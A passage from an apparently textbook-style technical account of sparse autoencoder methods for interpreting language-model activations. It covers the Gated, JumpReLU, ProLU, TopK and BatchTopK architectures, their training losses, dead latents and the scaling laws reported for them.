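The penalty is 38% of its maximum for a latent that adds a vector of length 0.1 to the reconstruction, and 99.9% for one that adds a vector of length 1. Above that length, the penalty is almost exactly a count of active latents. The setup also replaced the ReLU with an activation function that has a separate learned threshold for each latent, so the penalty was no longer the only way to remove weak activations.

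## Separating whether a latent is on from how strongly: Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

Wright and Sharkey had to freeze the encoder during their repair, because training any part of it switched on many more latents. A ReLU encoder is hard to repair because it uses the same number to determine whether a latent is active (the number is above zero) and how strongly. An L1 penalty on that number helps keep most latents off, but it also makes the active ones too weak. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the Gated autoencoder, which computes the two separately and applies the penalty only to the part that switches latents on.

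### Why a ReLU does both jobs badly

The problem would remain even without shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is present on half of all inputs. When it is present, the encoder's score for it averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When it is absent, the score averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1, because other features with overlapping directions interfere.

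A ReLU with no bias measures a feature correctly when it is present, but also fires on half of the inputs where it is absent. A bias of −1 reduces that half to 16%, but it also subtracts 1 from the correct values, so a score of 2 becomes 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but exaggerates the variation, so a score of 1.5 gives 1 and a score of 2.5 gives 3.

The better function outputs zero for scores below 1 and leaves higher scores unchanged. It has the same 16% false-alarm rate, misses the feature about 2% of the time, and doesn't distort the scores it keeps. The example only gives an intuition, and the paper did not test whether real latents behave this way.

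### The gate and the magnitude

The Gated encoder gives each latent two scores:

$$\pi_i(x) = w_i\cdot(x-b_{\text{dec}}) + b^{\text{gate}}_i, \qquad m_i(x) = e^{r_i}\,w_i\cdot(x-b_{\text{dec}}) + b^{\text{mag}}_i.$$

The latent is active only if the gate score π is positive. Its value is then ReLU(m), where m is the magnitude score. Both scores use the same encoder row w, so they measure the input along the same direction, but each has its own bias, and the learned number r rescales the magnitude score. Sharing the rows adds only two numbers per latent, while using two separate encoder matrices would have made the autoencoder 50% larger.

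Training the gate is awkward. Its output is either 0 or 1, so an L1 penalty on that output would have zero slope almost everywhere. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore penalise the positive part of the gate score itself, and they add another reconstruction term:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}(f)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_i) + \lVert x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi))\rVert_2^2.$$

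The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The penalty pushes gate scores down, and without the last term nothing would push the gate biases back up. The last term treats the gate scores as the latents' values and measures how well they reconstruct the activation, which keeps the gate open for features that help with reconstruction. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the encoder without changing the dictionary.

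The gate scores therefore shrink as the latents of an L1 autoencoder do, but only the sign of each gate score affects the output. In the earlier one-latent example, with λ = 1, the best gate score for a target x is x − 0.5 when x is above 0.5. The magnitude score has no penalty, so it can equal x. Targets of 0.3, 1.2 and 3 then give outputs of 0, 1.2 and 3, with no shrinkage. An L0 penalty gave the same three values, but its cut-off is 1 instead of 0.5.

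The additional term requires a second pass through the decoder, so each training step needs about 50% more computation. The increase in total training time is usually smaller, because much of that time goes into producing or loading the language model's activations.

### Half the latents at equal fidelity

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated autoencoders with L1 autoencoders that had 50% more latents, to compensate for the extra computation that Gated autoencoders require. They used the single-layer language model GELU-1L and two larger ones, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the larger models, they took activations at several layers from the residual stream, the attention layers and the MLP outputs. They varied λ to trace each method's trade-off between L0 and loss recovered.

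The Gated frontier was better almost everywhere, with one exception among the Gemma sites. At many sites, a Gated autoencoder needed only about half as many active latents as an L1 autoencoder to recover as much of the model's loss. The results for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B show a typical gain. Here γ is the relative reconstruction bias, which is 1 when there is no shrinkage.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Loss recovered | γ |
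|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 21.3 | 95.73% | 0.82 |
| L1 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.88 |
| L1 | 46.4 | 97.95% | 0.87 |
| Gated | 8.2 | 96.15% | 1.00 |
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 1.00 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.53% | 1.00 |

With about 28 active latents, the L1 autoencoder raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.49, compared with 0.25 for the Gated one. Gated autoencoders also had a γ close to 1 on GELU-1L and Pythia-2.8B.

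Some of the other comparisons are less fair to L1 than they look. In the residual stream at layer 6 of Gemma-7B, every L1 autoencoder had at least 60% dead latents, while the Gated ones with similar L0 had hardly any. Part of the gap at that layer may come from L1 runs that went wrong, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the death of latents as unpredictable. At layer 20, though, at least 88% of the latents were alive in each of the three L1 autoencoders in the table, and the Gated autoencoders still had an advantage of about a factor of two.

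Another possible explanation is that L1 autoencoders have many weakly active latents, which raise L0 but contribute little. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that deleting them after training might be an easy way to close some of the gap. But Riggs and Brinkmann tried such pruning and found that it has a downside.

Five raters judged whether 150 latents from autoencoders trained on Pythia-2.8B were interpretable, and seven did the same for 192 latents from Gemma-7B autoencoders. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which method had produced them, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher than the baseline latents, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether Gated latents were more interpretable gave p = 0.060.

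This is weak evidence of an improvement but reasonable evidence against a large loss of interpretability. The conference version of the paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, adds that all the raters were its authors or their colleagues. They had experience reading latents, and the blinding protected against favouritism, but other people might set a different standard for what counts as an explanation.

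### L1 also spoils the directions

To test whether removing shrinkage could account for the whole improvement, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took trained L1 autoencoders for GELU-1L, froze their encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and bias for each latent's magnitude. The original encoder still determined which latents were active. The resulting autoencoder has the Gated architecture, and its magnitudes are free of the L1 penalty, but it keeps the directions learned during L1 training.

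This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the Gated autoencoder's gain in loss recovered. Both versions had the same number of latents, so most of the gain must come from better directions in the encoder, the decoder or both. Correcting the latents' values after training therefore can't undo all the harm done by the L1 penalty, which explains why Wright and Sharkey's fine-tuning helped only modestly.

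Another ablation supports the same conclusion. Performance fell when Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder in the auxiliary term, which let the shrunken gate scores influence the dictionary. Results also got slightly worse when they removed the scale r, or when they gave the gate and the magnitude separate encoder rows, despite the extra freedom this allowed.

They also tried to separate the dictionary's quality from the encoder's by discarding the encoders and using gradient pursuit, an iterative algorithm, to find a sparse non-negative code for each activation. At most levels of sparsity, Gated dictionaries did slightly better than L1 dictionaries. The best L1 dictionary, from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 99, performed about as well as the best Gated dictionary, from an autoencoder with an L0 of about 20.

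A dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 gave better codes with only 10 active latents than one trained at an L0 of 10. A strong L1 penalty therefore seems to damage the dictionary, although noise in the L0 measurement may exaggerate the effect. The Gated encoders also came closer to the iterative algorithm's performance. Since the best dictionaries of the two types were similar, much of the practical advantage probably comes from the encoder, which finds good codes at the sparsity it was trained for.

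### From a gate to a learned threshold

The Gated encoder looks more complicated than it is. Because both scores use the same encoder row, the gate opens at one particular value of the magnitude score:

$$\theta_i = b^{\text{mag}}_i - e^{r_i}\,b^{\text{gate}}_i.$$

If b_gate is −1, r is 0 and b_mag is 0, the threshold θ is 1. The latent outputs nothing for scores up to 1 and the full score above that. A trained Gated autoencoder is therefore equivalent to a single encoder with the activation function

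$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

when θ is positive. The name JumpReLU comes from a 2019 paper on defending networks against adversarial attacks. This raises the possibility of dropping the gate and learning θ directly.

Glen Taggart was working on the same idea in parallel and published *ProLU* in April 2024. Taggart wanted a latent's output to double when the strength of an active feature doubles. An ordinary ReLU latent with a negative bias doesn't do this, and no single rescaling corrects its output at every strength. ProLU passes on a score m unchanged if both m and m + b are positive, where b is a learned bias. When b is negative, this is a JumpReLU with the threshold −b. A similar function had appeared about ten years earlier in work on "zero-bias" autoencoders.

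The true gradient for b is zero, because a small change in b usually doesn't switch any latent on or off. Taggart invented two substitutes. One treats b as an ordinary ReLU bias, with a slope of 1 whenever the latent is active. The other treats the on-off switch as if it had the slope of a ReLU, which gives b a slope of m and the score a slope of 1 + m. Taggart kept the L1 penalty and found a better trade-off between L0 and the model's loss than with an ordinary ReLU under either the L1 or the square-root penalty.

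It was unclear why this worked. Using the invented gradient only for b, and the correct gradient for the score, gave significantly worse results. Taggart suspected that the invented gradients happened to point more towards a low L0 than the true gradient of the L1 loss does. In later tests by Gao and colleagues, ProLU reconstructed activations less accurately than Gated or TopK autoencoders at the same L0.

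### Training through the jump

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a way to train the thresholds with a clearer justification. Their JumpReLU autoencoder drops the L1 penalty altogether and charges for the number of active latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x)\rVert_0.$$

For a single activation, this loss gives no information about how to change a threshold. If a latent's score is 2 and its threshold is 0.6, moving the threshold to 0.7 changes neither the reconstruction nor the count. The loss changes only by jumping when the threshold crosses the score. The average loss over many activations does change with any small movement of the threshold, because the threshold crosses some of their scores.

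Suppose one latent's scores on 1,000 activations are spread evenly between 0 and 4. Each score equals the feature's true strength, the dictionary direction has length 1, and λ is 1. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 switches the latent off for the 25 activations with scores in between. This lowers the total penalty by 25 and raises the squared error by the sum of the 25 squared scores, about 10.6, so the total loss falls by about 14.4.

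Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the general gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,\pi_i(x)=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x}).$$

Here π_i is the latent's score before the threshold, and p_i(θ_i) is the density of scores at the threshold, which determines how many activations a small change in the threshold affects. The average of I is the extra squared error from switching the latent off for those activations, and λ is the resulting reduction in the penalty. The formula counts the latent as half on when its score is exactly at the threshold.

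In the example, switching the latent off at the threshold raises the reconstruction error by θ², or 0.36, and the density is 0.25. The gradient is therefore (0.36 − 1) × 0.25 = −0.16. Gradient descent raises the threshold until θ² equals λ, which happens at θ = 1, the same threshold that the hard-thresholding rule gives.

A batch of data almost never contains a score exactly equal to the threshold, so the gradient has to come from scores nearby. The estimate uses a window of width ε centred on the threshold:

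$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

N is the number of activations in the batch. The function K is 1 for scores inside the window and 0 outside it. This is kernel density estimation, a standard way of estimating a density from a sample.

With ε = 0.2 and the threshold still at 0.6, the window runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and contains 50 of the 1,000 scores. For the 25 above the threshold, the latent is on, the reconstruction is perfect and I is 0. For the 25 below it, I is 1.2 times the score, or 0.66 on average. The sum is 25 × 0.66 − 50 × 1 = −33.5. Dividing by Nε = 200 gives −0.1675, close to the true value of −0.16. A narrower window would reduce this bias but contain fewer scores, so the estimate would be noisier.

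In practice, nobody has to code this formula separately. The forward pass uses the real jump, and the backward pass replaces the missing derivatives with

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}}{\partial\theta} \to -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\lVert f\rVert_0}{\partial\theta} \to -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

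A stand-in of this kind is called a straight-through estimator. With it, ordinary automatic differentiation produces exactly the windowed estimate. Many straight-through estimators have little justification beyond working in practice, but this one approximates the gradient of the expected loss.

Only the thresholds receive these stand-in gradients. The encoder rows, the biases and the dictionary learn only from the reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty can't pull them away from accurate reconstruction as L1 does. In the discussion under *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the developers reported worse results when they also trained the other parameters through the estimator. The penalty matters as well as the activation function, since replacing L0 with L1 gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, not significantly better than that of Gated autoencoders.

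They scaled the activations to have a mean squared length of 1 and set ε to 0.001. With batches of 4,096 activations, this window is so narrow that it contains very few scores, even for frequently active latents. Training still worked, perhaps because each step moves a threshold only slightly and the noise averages out. Larger batches and smoother windows made little difference.

The same estimator works with other penalties that depend on the count. One version uses the penalty

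$$\lambda\left(\frac{\lVert f(x)\rVert_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}}-1\right)^2,$$

which is lowest when the number of active latents equals a chosen target. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested it on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The autoencoders ended up close to their targets and reconstructed about as well as those trained with the plain L0 penalty, so a researcher who wants a particular L0 doesn't have to search for the right λ.

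### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

For the main test, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of Gemma 2 9B at three depths. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest scores. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently raised the language model's loss less than Gated did. It was as good as TopK and often slightly better.

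JumpReLU's margin over TopK was small, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the method a "mild improvement". It was also more efficient per training step, because it needs neither Gated's auxiliary reconstruction nor TopK's sorting of the scores. Few of its latents died, even without resampling. The original Gated loss left about 40% of latents dead at layer 20 despite resampling, although Gated training no longer needed resampling once the penalty accounted for the length of the dictionary directions.

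Five raters judged 405 latents from 81 autoencoders and found the three types similarly interpretable. In an automated test on 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to predict the latent's activity. JumpReLU scored slightly higher than Gated on average, but scores varied far more within each type than between types. The test used the same text to write and check the explanations, although Gemini Flash did not see the true activity values when predicting. All these results are for autoencoders trained on a single language model, though preliminary experiments on Pythia gave very similar results.

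### Latents that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Like the tanh penalty, JumpReLU and TopK produced some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Gated autoencoders had fewer. These frequently active latents tended to be less interpretable, particularly in autoencoders with a high L0.

These latents never made up more than 0.06% of the dictionary, but they can still be a noticeable share of the latents active on a token. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, 0.06% is about 79. If each is active on 10% of tokens, about eight of them are active on an average token, out of fewer than 100 active latents in total. Someone looking at which latents are active across a sentence could therefore see these few repeatedly.

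An L0 penalty does not specifically discourage latents that fire on a large share of tokens. In research notes from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the average L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies. One latent active on half of all tokens therefore adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents each active on one token in a thousand. If the frequent latent improves reconstruction more, training will produce it instead of the 500 rare ones.

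They tried a penalty that grows faster for frequent latents. Writing p_i for the fraction of tokens on which latent i is active, it has the form

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

The constant p₀ sets the frequency above which the extra penalty dominates. With p₀ = 0.1, the total penalty on the 500 rare latents is 0.505λ, almost the same as before, while the penalty on the frequent one rises from 0.5λ to 3λ.

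On an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty removed nearly all the very frequent latents and barely changed the frequencies of the rest. Reconstruction at a given L0 became slightly worse but still compared well with TopK and Gated autoencoders. A simple average of interpretability scores showed no clear benefit. When Smith and colleagues weighted each latent by how often it fires, the new penalty usually beat ordinary JumpReLU, though Gated autoencoders still scored best at low L0.

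It is unclear whether these latents should be removed. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that they might represent something real that is present on many tokens and takes several dimensions to describe. If so, breaking it into rarer latents would raise the interpretability score but take the autoencoder further from the language model's own features. The developers agreed that this was plausible and described the penalty as a proof of concept.

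*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives evidence that very frequent latents represent real features of the activations. Most of them come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. A latent can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions along an axis needs two latents, which would explain the pairs. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different frequent latents, but these span the same subspace. The subspace therefore seems to be a stable property of the activations, even though the choice of individual directions within it is arbitrary.

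### Anthropic's recipe and later uses

Anthropic's training setup, published in January 2025, combines the JumpReLU function with the tanh penalty described earlier. The main difference from the original method is that Anthropic lets the gradient through the jump reach every parameter, so the sparsity penalty trains the encoder and the dictionary as well as the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that this worked less well, but they tested it with an L0 penalty and a different window.

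The window is much wider, with ε set to 2. After Anthropic's usual rescaling, activations with 4,096 entries have an average length of 64, so the window is about 3% of that length, compared with about 0.1% in the original setup. Far more scores therefore contribute to each threshold's gradient, but the estimate is more biased.

Several other choices are meant to keep latents alive:

- Before training, Anthropic sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input. In a dictionary of a million latents, each one starts out active on 1% of inputs.
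- The sparsity coefficient starts at zero and rises steadily until the last step, with 20 as a reasonable final value. Training therefore begins with very dense codes and thins them out gradually.
- A small extra penalty applies to latents that are not active, in proportion to how far they fall short of their thresholds. It gives dead latents a gradient. Because most latents are inactive on almost every input, its coefficient is only 0.000003.

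Anthropic did not test most of these choices separately, so readers can't tell from the published notes which ones matter. The notes came without sample code or benchmarks, and few people outside the company seem to have used the recipe at first.

*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 post by a researcher who had compared Anthropic's method with the original, describes the original as very difficult to train. It needed around 2 billion tokens, and for the first billion or so, changing the sparsity coefficient seemed to have no effect on L0. Anthropic's version responded to the coefficient about as readily as an L1 autoencoder does. It also worked in the researcher's toy models, where the original never did.

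In one toy model with a known number of active features, the L0 of Anthropic's version tended to settle near the correct value over a range of coefficients, though L1 autoencoders did this even more consistently. On Gemma 2 2B, Anthropic's version also did better than BatchTopK, a popular successor to TopK, in a test of recognising known concepts from 16 latents, but only at high L0. The method is now part of SAELens, an open library for training sparse autoencoders.

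Google DeepMind used its own version of JumpReLU for the Gemma Scope autoencoders. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the activations of Gemma 2 models for 195,000 clinical questions and answers. They argue that an autoencoder trained on general text uses its limited dictionary for common, generic patterns. Restricting the data to medicine improved both the reconstructions and the interpretability of the latents. Because this gain came from the choice of text, it suggests that some of the remaining error in general-purpose autoencoders has little to do with the sparsity penalty.

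### Jumps in a model that has none

A Gated or JumpReLU latent can jump from zero to a substantial value when its input changes slightly. The layers of the language models under study contain no such jumps. An autoencoder with jumps might therefore fit the activations too closely, or pick out features that the language model could not easily compute. Bricken and colleagues rejected iterative solvers because of a related concern.

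Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that they see no evidence of overfitting. Their autoencoders accurately reconstructed activations not seen in training, and human raters found the latents at least as interpretable as those of ReLU autoencoders. These results address the worry about overfitting better than the worry about the features, because they don't prove that the language model uses the latents in its computation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

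The jumps also cause a practical problem for integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each part of a network contributes to an output. The method changes an input gradually from a starting point to its actual value and adds up the effects predicted by the slopes along the way. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 1 and its score rises from 0 to 3. The latent's value also rises from 0 to 3, but the slope is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the predicted effects add up to only 2, which leaves out the jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

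## Fixing the number of active latents, and training at scale: TopK and its successors

Training an L1 autoencoder on a large model brings two problems besides shrinkage. Finding a λ that gives the intended L0 takes a lot of compute, and as the dictionary grows, more of its latents die. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the first problem by removing the L1 penalty and reduced the second with two changes to the training procedure.

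### The price of tuning λ

The relationship between λ and L0 isn't fixed, so it can't be used to shorten the search. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained JumpReLU autoencoders to have about 16, 32 or 64 active latents per token. This took λ values of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. Going from 64 active latents to 16 required multiplying λ by 5 on GPT-2 small and by 20 on Gemma 2 2B. JumpReLU uses an L0 penalty, but Anthropic's sweep, described earlier, shows that L1 autoencoders are just as unpredictable.

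Gao and colleagues tried five values of λ and four learning rates for their L1 baselines on GPT-2 small. This kind of search is practical on a small model, but on a model the size of GPT-4, a run that ends with the wrong L0 wastes a lot of computation.

Tuning λ also complicates comparisons between dictionaries of different sizes. The total loss includes the penalty, so losses at different values of λ are not comparable, as Anthropic points out in its April 2024 notes. Even at a fixed λ, a lower loss can mean better reconstruction, a smaller L1 norm or both.

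### How a latent dies

While a latent is active, the L1 penalty pushes its value down with constant strength λ. The squared error pushes it up with strength 2d·(x − x̂), where d is the latent's dictionary direction and x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the autoencoder has not reconstructed. The latent grows only if d matches that remainder well enough for 2d·(x − x̂) to exceed λ.

Early in training, the reconstruction loss usually pushes a latent's activation up less strongly than the L1 penalty pushes it down. Dictionary directions start out random, so in 512 dimensions the cosine between a latent's direction and the remainder, the part of the input not yet reconstructed, is typically about 0.04. If the remainder has length 5, the upward push is about 2 × 5 × 0.04 = 0.4. With λ = 1, the penalty pushes down more than twice as hard, so each training step lowers the latent's encoder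 bias and turns its encoder row away from the inputs that activate it. Eventually the latent's score may be negative on every input, and from then on it receives no gradient.

Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic described this as the penalty "killing off features before they find a useful direction". This may also explain why raising λ slowly from zero helps, since latents have some time to find a direction before the penalty reaches full strength.

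The share of dead latents grew quickly with dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet. With the same λ, about 2% of latents were dead in Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million, which left about 12 million alive. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported fewer than 1% dead with the same recipe, and no trouble with dictionaries of several million latents, so results from smaller models did not reliably predict what would happen in Sonnet.

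Latents in a very wide dictionary may die partly because they get little training. In the 34-million-latent dictionary trained by Templeton and colleagues, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so the average latent was active on less than one token in 110,000. Some of the "dead" latents may simply activate rarely, because the paper counted a latent as dead if it was inactive for 10 million tokens.

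Latents can also die without an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with about 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, without any countermeasures, and up to 90% of the latents died. In TopK, a latent outside the k highest scores gets no gradient, a problem Makhzani and Frey had seen on a small scale in 2013. The L1 baselines, which used resampling or a gradual increase in λ, ended up with about as few dead latents as the TopK autoencoders with countermeasures, or fewer, so dead latents are not a reason to prefer TopK to L1.

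### TopK

TopK is the rule from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the k highest scores:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

The decoder is unchanged. A researcher who wants 32 active latents sets k to 32 and trains once. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU so that no value is negative, but for reasonable choices of k the highest scores are almost always positive anyway.

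Without an L1 penalty, the autoencoder can't lower its loss by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate, so constraining those vectors to unit length is optional. Gao and colleagues kept the constraint because it slightly lowered the reconstruction error.

TopK is closely related to JumpReLU, because keeping the k highest scores is the same as applying a threshold just below the k-th highest. In JumpReLU each latent has its own threshold, which is the same for every input, whereas in TopK all latents share one threshold, which changes with each input so that exactly k scores pass.

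Very sparse codes also save computation. When only 32 of a million latents are nonzero, most of the matrix multiplications in training can skip the zeros, and only the encoder's forward pass has to process every latent. In theory this reduces training compute by up to a factor of six, and Gao and colleagues wrote their own GPU code to take advantage of the sparsity.

### Keeping a large dictionary alive

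The first countermeasure is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, as Anthropic did independently that spring. The two matrices can still diverge during training. If they start out unrelated, a latent can score highly on an input to which its dictionary direction is irrelevant, so activating it mostly adds error. Initializing them as transposes also substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

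The second is an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, which gives dead latents something to learn:

1. Flag every latent that has not been active for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the remaining error of the main reconstruction, e = x − x̂.
3. Among the flagged latents, take the 512 with the highest scores and decode them into a vector ê.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss, multiplied by 1/32.

The dead latents thus learn to reconstruct what the active latents miss. Once a dead latent does this well enough, its score reaches the top k on some inputs and it is no longer dead. Unlike resampling, AuxK works continuously, and it adds only about 10% to training compute because it reuses scores that the encoder has already computed. At very large scale, the auxiliary loss occasionally produced invalid numbers, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero when this happened.

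With either measure, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then generally fell. The largest test was an autoencoder with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Only 7% of its latents were dead at the end.

### TopK against ReLU, ProLU and Gated

On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than L1-trained ReLU and ProLU autoencoders with the same L0, and about as well as Gated ones. TopK did even better when Gao and colleagues measured the language model's loss, and with 131,072 latents it beat all three alternatives by this measure. Their similar comparisons on GPT-4 gave consistent results, though they had less confidence in those runs.

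At an L0 of 128, the advantage over ReLU also grew with dictionary size because TopK's error fell faster, so a comparison between small dictionaries understates the gap between large ones.

Shrinkage explains only part of this gap. In the test described earlier, Gao and colleagues corrected the values of a ReLU autoencoder's active latents, but its reconstructions were still worse than TopK's. The ReLU autoencoder must therefore also have had a worse dictionary or activated the wrong latents, which agrees with what Rajamanoharan and colleagues found.

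Another experiment suggests that a strong L1 penalty does damage during training. To get a ReLU autoencoder with a low L0, it was sometimes better to train with a small penalty coefficient λ and then keep only the highest activations than to train with a larger λ. This fits the earlier finding that L1 dictionaries trained at a high L0 gave better codes even when only ten latents could be active.

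In a smaller comparison published on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, TopK and Gated autoencoders performed similarly. The results don't establish how either compares with Anthropic's standard L1 autoencoders, because Anthropic had optimized those more and had not yet implemented OpenAI's remedy for dead latents.

Even with these improvements, the reconstructions were not good in absolute terms. When GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from the autoencoder with 16 million latents, it performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Some of this loss may reflect insufficient training, because Gao and colleagues had to stop the autoencoder's training run before it converged.

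### A scaling law for latents and sparsity

Because k is fixed, the reconstruction error can serve as the measure of progress, with no penalty mixed in. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 until the error stopped falling, and fitted a formula for the final error in terms of the number of latents n and the number of active latents k:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

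L is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. Only the left-hand term depends on n. The other term is the lower limit on L for a given k, however many latents there are.

For n = 2²⁰, or about a million latents, and k = 32, the logarithms are 13.86 and 3.47. The exponent of the left-hand term is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.236 − 2.018 = −1.853, which gives 0.157. The exponent of the floor is −1.32 − 0.295 = −1.615, which gives 0.199. The predicted error is their sum, about 0.36, so the autoencoder would explain about 64% of the variance. Here is the same calculation for four combinations:

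| Latents | k | Part that falls with n | Floor | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.36 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 128 | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.28 |

Making the number of active latents, k, four times larger reduces the error more than making the dictionary eight times larger. The larger dictionary also helps more when k is larger. It removes 29% of the part of the error that depends on n when k = 32, and 37% when k = 128. The formula only holds for small k, because reconstruction becomes trivial once k is close to the number of entries in the activation.

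The floor makes up more than half of the predicted error for a million latents and k = 32. Gao and colleagues were initially unsure that there should be a floor, but the formula fitted much better with one. They suggest that it may come from noise in the activations, or from structure that a sparse sum of directions can't capture. If they are right, no improvement to the sparsity penalty would remove that part of the error.

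Larger dictionaries also need more data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n to the power 0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents took about 4.5 times as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens, so it rose about 45 times. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

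If the goal is instead the lowest error for a given amount of computation, without waiting for convergence, the conference version of the paper by Gao and colleagues gives the fit

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where C is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own pretraining. Ten times more compute removes only about 18% of the error above 0.09. They consider this a questionable way to choose a dictionary, since a wider one can reach a lower error more easily without having better latents. Language models themselves keep growing too, and with k held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

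### The same budget for every token

TopK uses k latents on every token, however simple or complicated the token's activation is. Gao and colleagues called this "likely suboptimal" and said it would be better to fix the average L0. For example, most language models put the same special token at the start of each text. Its activation is identical every time, so one latent can reconstruct it, but TopK with k = 32 activates another 31.

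It is also hard to increase the number of active latents after training. When Gao and colleagues let a trained TopK autoencoder use slightly more than k latents, the reconstruction improved a little, but beyond that it got much worse. A fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, did even worse once the average number (L0) exceeded k. Adding one eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k during training fixed both problems, but slightly increased the error at k.

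BatchTopK builds the flexibility into training. For a batch of B activations, Bussmann and colleagues put all the scores together, keep the kB highest and set the others to zero. The average L0 in the batch is still k, but one token can use more latents than another. As an example, take k = 2, two tokens, and four latents whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles, so that dropping a latent adds the square of its score to the error:

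| | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 6, 5, 4, 1 | 6, 5 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Token B | 2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 0.5 | 2 |
| Total squared error | | 17.10 | 1.35 |

TopK can drop a latent with a score of 4 on token A while keeping one with a score of 0.5 on token B. In that case, BatchTopK would keep the latent on token A and drop the one on token B.

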